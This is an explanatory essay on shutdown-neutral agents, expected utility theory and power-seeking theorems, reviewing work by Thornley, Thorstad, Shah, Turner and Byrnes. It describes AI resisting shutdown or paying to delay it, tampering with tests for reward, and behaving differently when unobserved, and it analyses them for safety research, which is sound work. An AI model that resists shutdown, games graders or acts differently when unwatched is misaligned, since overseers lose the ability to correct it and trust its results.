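| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, speech scores 4 | 40% chance, speech scores 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% chance, speech scores 3 | 70% chance, speech scores 8 | 6.5 |

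A model that maximises its expected score changes the odds. A neutral model compares the scores separately for each shutdown time. It leaves the odds alone, because doing so gives a better speech whether the shutdown is early (a score of 4 rather than 3) or late (9 rather than 8).

The proof doesn't apply if the agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up, or if it blocks a shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the off switch. Thornley suggests guarding against such accidents by having several ways to switch the agent off. An agent might also build other agents that lack its neutrality, though Thornley expects that the agent would find it easier to copy itself.

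Benavoli and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the assistance game. They add a shutdown instruction, which the machine can block or trigger itself, and argue that safety requires incomplete preferences and utilities that violate continuity. A designer might therefore want an agent to break two of the conditions that capable agents were supposed to satisfy, completeness and continuity.

### Training and testing neutral agents

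To train such an agent, developers put it through the same task many times and reduce its reward for choosing the same length too often. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tested this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. On run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of this length.

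Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent can choose a short or a long trajectory on each run. It chose the short one on its first two runs. On the third run, choosing short again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing long multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

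*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks on grids they had never seen. The trained agents chose between lengths fairly evenly and collected 74 per cent of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

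A later version of the study, from June 2026, trained two language models on 2,048 questions that offered a choice between a shorter and a longer run. It then gave them 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, which were unlike anything in the training.

| Model | Average chance of changing the odds | Questions where this was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 62% | 59% |
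| Qwen3-8B, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 23% | 0% |

The models learned to choose at random between lengths, and this also made them less likely to pay for a later shutdown, as Thornley had predicted. But if their answers are sampled from these probabilities, they still pay in 23 to 30 per cent of cases, while a truly neutral agent would never pay. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, where changing the odds meant influencing a human overseer, training reduced the rate from 91 to 47 per cent. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so we don't know whether the effect would hold for an agent doing long tasks with real tools.

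The Llama model also learned something slightly different from neutrality. It tended to avoid changing the odds even when doing so would improve its score for every shutdown time, whereas a neutral agent should make that change.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether such agents are needed or useful. Thornley's theorems are about an agent deciding whether to interfere with its off switch when nobody has asked it to stop. That agent might still stop if asked, and Thorstad compares it to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may stop even if it would otherwise prefer to continue.

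This shows that complete preferences needn't lead to resistance. But it relies on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard in case training fails to make it care. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of sharing our values and still be willing to stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. That may be true, but a safeguard that doesn't depend on it would be reassuring.

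Thorstad's objection about lost performance is harder to answer. The tests give an agent the top score for usefulness if it does as well as possible given the length of its run. Suppose a short run yields one coin, and pressing a button leads to a longer run that yields 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average, yet both receive the top score. The gap between their average yields grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

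Thornley expects the loss to be smaller outside such tests, because an agent that can only change the odds of shutdown behaves like a maximiser that treats those odds as fixed. But we sometimes want an agent to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't spend two minutes charging when it could be delivering parcels. Its developers could charge it themselves, or count only a press of the off switch as a shutdown, but they would have to think of such cases in advance. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured how much neutral agents achieve in total, however long they run.

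## What expected utility maximisation implies about an AI's behaviour

Any definite rule of behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. So even if a capable AI maximises expected utility, we can't predict what it will do until we know, or assume, something about what it assigns utility to.

### Shah's argument

Many people in AI safety thought the danger followed more directly. As Shah describes their reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a superintelligent agent would notice any inconsistency that people could notice, so we should model it as maximising expected utility, and agents that maximise expected utility are dangerous.

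Shah rejects the last step. The dangers people worry about, such as an AI resisting shutdown, come from agents that pursue goals in the everyday sense, or from machines built to collect as much reward as possible.

1. Any policy maximises its action-matching utility function.
2. So some agents that maximise expected utility, such as the twitching robot, have no goals in the everyday sense.
3. So we can't infer that an AI has such goals, or is dangerous, just from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

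The argument is valid, and even several of its critics accept it. In a comment under the post, Shah checks it intuitively by imagining a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything exactly. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are about lotteries, so in this universe they require little more than transitive preferences. An AI could surely be as dangerous there as here, but it's hard to believe that the danger follows from transitivity.

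In the post, Shah disputes only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, and doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Shah sets aside the separate claim that people are especially likely to build goal-directed systems. In later comments, Shah said that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than theorems, which doesn't make them wrong. Shah also came to think that training large neural networks with rewards might well produce very powerful AI, which would probably be strongly goal-directed.

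### Utility for outcomes and utility for actions

The behaviour that expected utility maximisation implies depends heavily on what has utility. In a small example, a robot can go left into a cupboard or right into a kitchen, and whichever door it takes locks behind it. Each room has three buttons, and the robot will press one. The kitchen buttons make tea, coffee and soup, while the cupboard buttons do nothing.

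We know that the robot maximises utility, but not what it values. To represent our ignorance, we draw each utility independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. If we assign utilities to outcomes, we draw four, one each for the cupboard, tea, coffee and soup. Each is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

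If we assign utilities to sequences of actions, there are six utilities. "Left, then the first button" has a different utility from "left, then the second button", even though nothing else in the world differs. Three sequences start with each direction, so going right is best with probability 1/2, and knowing that the robot maximises utility doesn't help us predict which way it will go.

| What has utility | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | Chance that right is best |
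|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Sequences of actions | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The room the robot ends up in | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A robot could also care about both the outcome and its actions. Suppose the utility of each sequence is the sum of one number for the outcome and another for the actions, and we draw all the numbers from the same normal distribution. Going right is then best about 58 per cent of the time, so giving equal weight to actions removes most of the tendency to go right.

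Shah doubts that it is enough to say an AI cares about states of the world, because a full description of the world includes the position of every button and the robot's memory of pressing it. Under that description, the cupboard leads to three different states and the probability returns to 1/2. To get 3/4, we have to describe the world only by coarse features, such as whether there is any soup.

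### Turner's theorems on power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general results of this kind. The proofs count the ways of rearranging any given set of rewards, so they don't need to assume that utilities are random draws. Suppose the four outcomes in the robot's world have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the 10 is on the right in 18 of them, as the largest reward would be for any four different numbers. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative, whichever numbers we start with.

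They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ is its discount factor. We average over the reward functions we think possible. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front stops the total growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent resting places has a power of 2/3, or 3/4 if there are three.

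Turner and colleagues proved that if the options left open by one choice include a copy of those left open by another, most reward functions favour the choice that leaves more options. They also proved that, for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favour avoiding any given state with no exit. Researchers often model shutdown as one such state, so most reward functions in those models favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

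An agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't have this tendency. It compares the cupboard with the kitchen itself and ignores what the buttons do, so each direction is equally likely to be best. The forecast therefore holds only for an agent that cares about the future as well as about outcomes.

The theorems assume that the world is finite, that the agent observes all of it, and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the last two assumptions. They found similar tendencies in many less capable decision-makers, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that we can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing a setting. To apply either result, we still have to decide which reward functions are likely. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to write good reward functions, so some rearrangements of a reward function are more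 likely than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner later worked out how the tendency depends on what the utilities are assigned to. In one example, an agent has four moves to change a four-pixel picture, and each move flips one pixel. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and the picture never changes again. With utilities drawn at random, the chances for starting with pixel 1 compared with starting with pixel 2 are as follows.

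| What has utility | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Chance that surviving is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 64 | 98% |
| The sequence of pictures and actions | 64 | 64 | 50% |

An agent with preferences over histories can still be predictable. If it cares about the whole history of what it sees, it has even more reason to survive than if it cares only about how things end. That prediction fails when the agent can also assign any utility to its own actions. Turner adds that these figures carry over to preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because each set of such preferences corresponds to a utility function. Coherent preferences over outcomes are therefore some evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open, but coherent preferences over sequences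 that include its actions are not.

### From counting reward functions to predicting agents

Turner has since put a warning on some of his posts about the theorems because the posts treat a reward function as the agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception about how AI systems learn. In training, rewards strengthen or weaken the processes inside a network that produced its behaviour. The finished network needn't have reward as its goal, so a proof about which policies are best for a given reward function may not describe it. Turner had also noted that the theorems don't directly show that agents will seek money or social influence.

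Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting of outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the robot's world, suppose the cupboard offers ten harmless dreams, such as counting different flocks of sheep. Ten of the thirteen outcomes are now on the left, so going left is best with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If the theorems predict real behaviour, developers can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible AI would treat all the dreams as much the same, we can't count them separately, and it's unclear why we should count the kitchen's outcomes separately either.

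The number of states is therefore a poor guide by itself, because it depends on how finely we describe outcomes, which is an old problem. Counting three outcomes in the kitchen is easier to justify, since many plausible goals depend on whether there is tea or soup and few depend on which sheep the robot counts. But this justification requires some knowledge of the agent's likely goals, and counting states was supposed to work without it.

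Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about any actual agent from the rearrangements. A robot that values the cupboard most will go left, even if it would have gone right under 18 of the 24 arrangements. The count would matter if training were equally likely to produce each arrangement, but it isn't. Someone who trains a robot to make soup is much more likely to get one that values soup, or something close to soup, than one that values the cupboard.

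Showing that an agent values power also falls well short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates the claims that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with random desires have some bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. But Thorstad reports that Gallow also points out that disempowering humans could close off options, by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

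*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true, but may not help much in predicting behaviour, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power until we know what it wants. For example, owning a house gives someone more power over where to sleep than having the same sum in cash, but less power over where to travel. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The theorems therefore seem most useful as a warning about agents that already care about distant outcomes and have a realistic way to take control.

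### What the original argument was meant to show

In a review of the post, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts Shah's logic but thinks it answers a claim that Yudkowsky didn't make. Shah objected to inferring that an agent has goals because it maximises expected utility. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that already has goals. Coherence arguments then show that the agent must maximise expected utility, so, on this reading, expected utility theory is the right mathematics for studying it.

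On Kosoy's reading, we can't infer from the argument whether AI will have goals, and Kosoy agrees that it also implies little about goal-directed agents unless we restrict their utility functions. Kosoy expects such agents for other reasons. People may need powerful AI to defend them against dangerous AI, and Kosoy thinks this requires long-term plans that only a goal-directed system can make well.

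Shah replied that a system can plan without seeking power. Google Maps, for example, plans routes for people, who then do the driving themselves. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works within a model of the world that its designers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own, and would learn from any good enough model that resources and survival are useful. That is plausible, but it establishes only the first of Thorstad's three claims, because a system can know that more computing power would help without trying to get it.

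Chess programs play far better than any human, yet nobody in the discussion could point to one that shut down other programs to get more memory. One explanation is that their outcomes are board positions and their actions are chess moves, so nothing outside the game has any utility. Another commenter described how it could still happen. Suppose a program searches so widely early in a game that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system closes other programs. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training would reinforce the wide search, even though nothing in the chess program represents other programs. This scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that the side effects of an AI's actions can matter even when its utility function covers only a game.

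Grace, who expects agents to resolve conflicts among their preferences, makes a different reply to Shah. She accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, so coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour much more likely. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars are behaving identically, and we could write an action-matching function for both, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

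This reply addresses the weakest point in Shah's argument, which is that it deals with logical possibility, while forecasts are about probabilities. But the reply works only if the AI has something like preferences inside it, and it leaves open whether those preferences are about outcomes.

### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on the missing premise

Years after Shah's post, Yudkowsky commented under it that the objection had missed the point. His example was an agent like the earlier fruit trader, which can be defended, using Shah's construction, by supposing that it values the circle of trades for its own sake. Yudkowsky answered that in almost any training environment that grades later results, strategies that go in circles get lower grades. Training would therefore remove the strange preference, as evolution has mostly removed such behaviour from animals' daily lives.

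Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the full argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the AI, and the second is that such an AI, if competent enough, will seek power and resist shutdown. Coherence arguments help with the second part, but Shah's point was that we also need the first. An agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment would have no reason to take over anything, however competently it satisfied that desire. Yudkowsky's comment supports the first part by arguing that developers train AI systems on results. Byrnes calls this a perfectly valid argument, but it is a prediction about developers and training, not a consequence of the theorems.

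Another participant objected that people have long used the term "coherence arguments" for the whole set of claims, including those about training. That part of the dispute is mostly about words. A more useful disagreement concerned a classroom of teenagers trading pretend shares. Byrnes imagined that they don't care about ending up with pretend money and only want the prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who did want the money could make easy profits, but nothing in the theorems would stop the teenagers from trading this way. The other participant answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave consistently.

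A market becomes consistent because traders who lose money are removed, whether or not each trader cares about money. AI systems could go through a similar process if developers keep the ones that get results and discard the rest. How much this tells us about the surviving systems depends on how strictly developers select and what they measure.

Byrnes strongly expects that powerful AI will by default care almost exclusively about outcomes. He still stresses that this premise is unproven, because without a proof, developers may be able to build an AI that also cares about other things. For example, an AI might want to get a task done but also want to remain under human control while doing it. Wanting to remain under human control is partly a preference about the AI's own conduct, which a utility function over final outcomes can't express.

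### What training on results makes likely

Training removes a preference about how to act only if the preference lowers the AI's grade. Suppose an AI can write a program honestly and pass the test 70 per cent of the time, or tamper with the test and pass 90 per cent of the time. If a pass earns 1 point and the grader checks nothing else, training will favour tampering. If the grader catches half of the tampering and deducts a penalty each time, tampering earns an average of 0.9 points minus half the penalty, while honesty earns 0.7. Training then favours honesty if the penalty is above 0.4.

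Even then, the grades don't show whether the AI has learned to dislike tampering or only to dislike getting caught. Either kind of AI might behave well throughout training and differently afterwards, if it could tell nobody was checking.

An AI may also learn to care about a different outcome from the one its developers intended. In an example that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Both agents seem to value something about the world, so training on results worked as Yudkowsky would expect, but the developers couldn't have predicted the agents' behaviour from the intended task.

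Language models first learn in a different way, by imitating human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that they owe most of their abilities to this imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for the chance that a model solves a hard mathematical problem: 10^−50 before training, 0.1 per cent after it has learned to predict text, 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. Measured in factors of ten, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of that improvement. A model that imitates people picks up their habits as well as their skills, and many human habits, such as telling the truth when a lie would help, aren't simply ways to reach a goal.

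Byrnes therefore thinks that the kindness of language models up to about 2024 was probably not a cover for hidden plans. He is more worried about training on checkable answers, because it rewards any method that succeeds. He cites users' reports that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors, and notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. Developers can fix the bugs, but he doubts that they can entirely remove the trade-off between competence and good conduct. He says that imitation will explain less of what models do if developers greatly expand training on results. He is most pessimistic about a future kind of AI that learns from rewards without imitating anyone, because it would not start with human habits.

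Thorstad expects broad training to have the opposite effect. He thinks that simple agents learn crude goals because they see so little of the world, and that systems trained on most of human knowledge are less likely to do so. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but this shows only that the model can recognise what people would object to. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences can have little effect on how hard they work, so an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task.

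A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests asking how much an AI cares about what happens in the future, instead of whether it maximises expected utility. Language models trained to be helpful and honest may learn to want to remain so, which is a preference about the future. This preference would give them some reason to resist changes to their values, though another preference, such as accepting correction, could outweigh it.

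Developers can test how an AI weighs success against following a rule by giving it tasks in which following the rule lowers its chance of success, and varying by how much. Suppose an AI follows a rule against tampering when tampering would raise its chance of success from 70 to 75 per cent, but breaks it when tampering would raise the chance to 90 per cent. Developers could then use a utility function that includes both the result and the conduct to predict its choices when the gain is between those two. For the prediction to be useful after release, they would also have to run the test when the AI has no reason to think anyone is watching.
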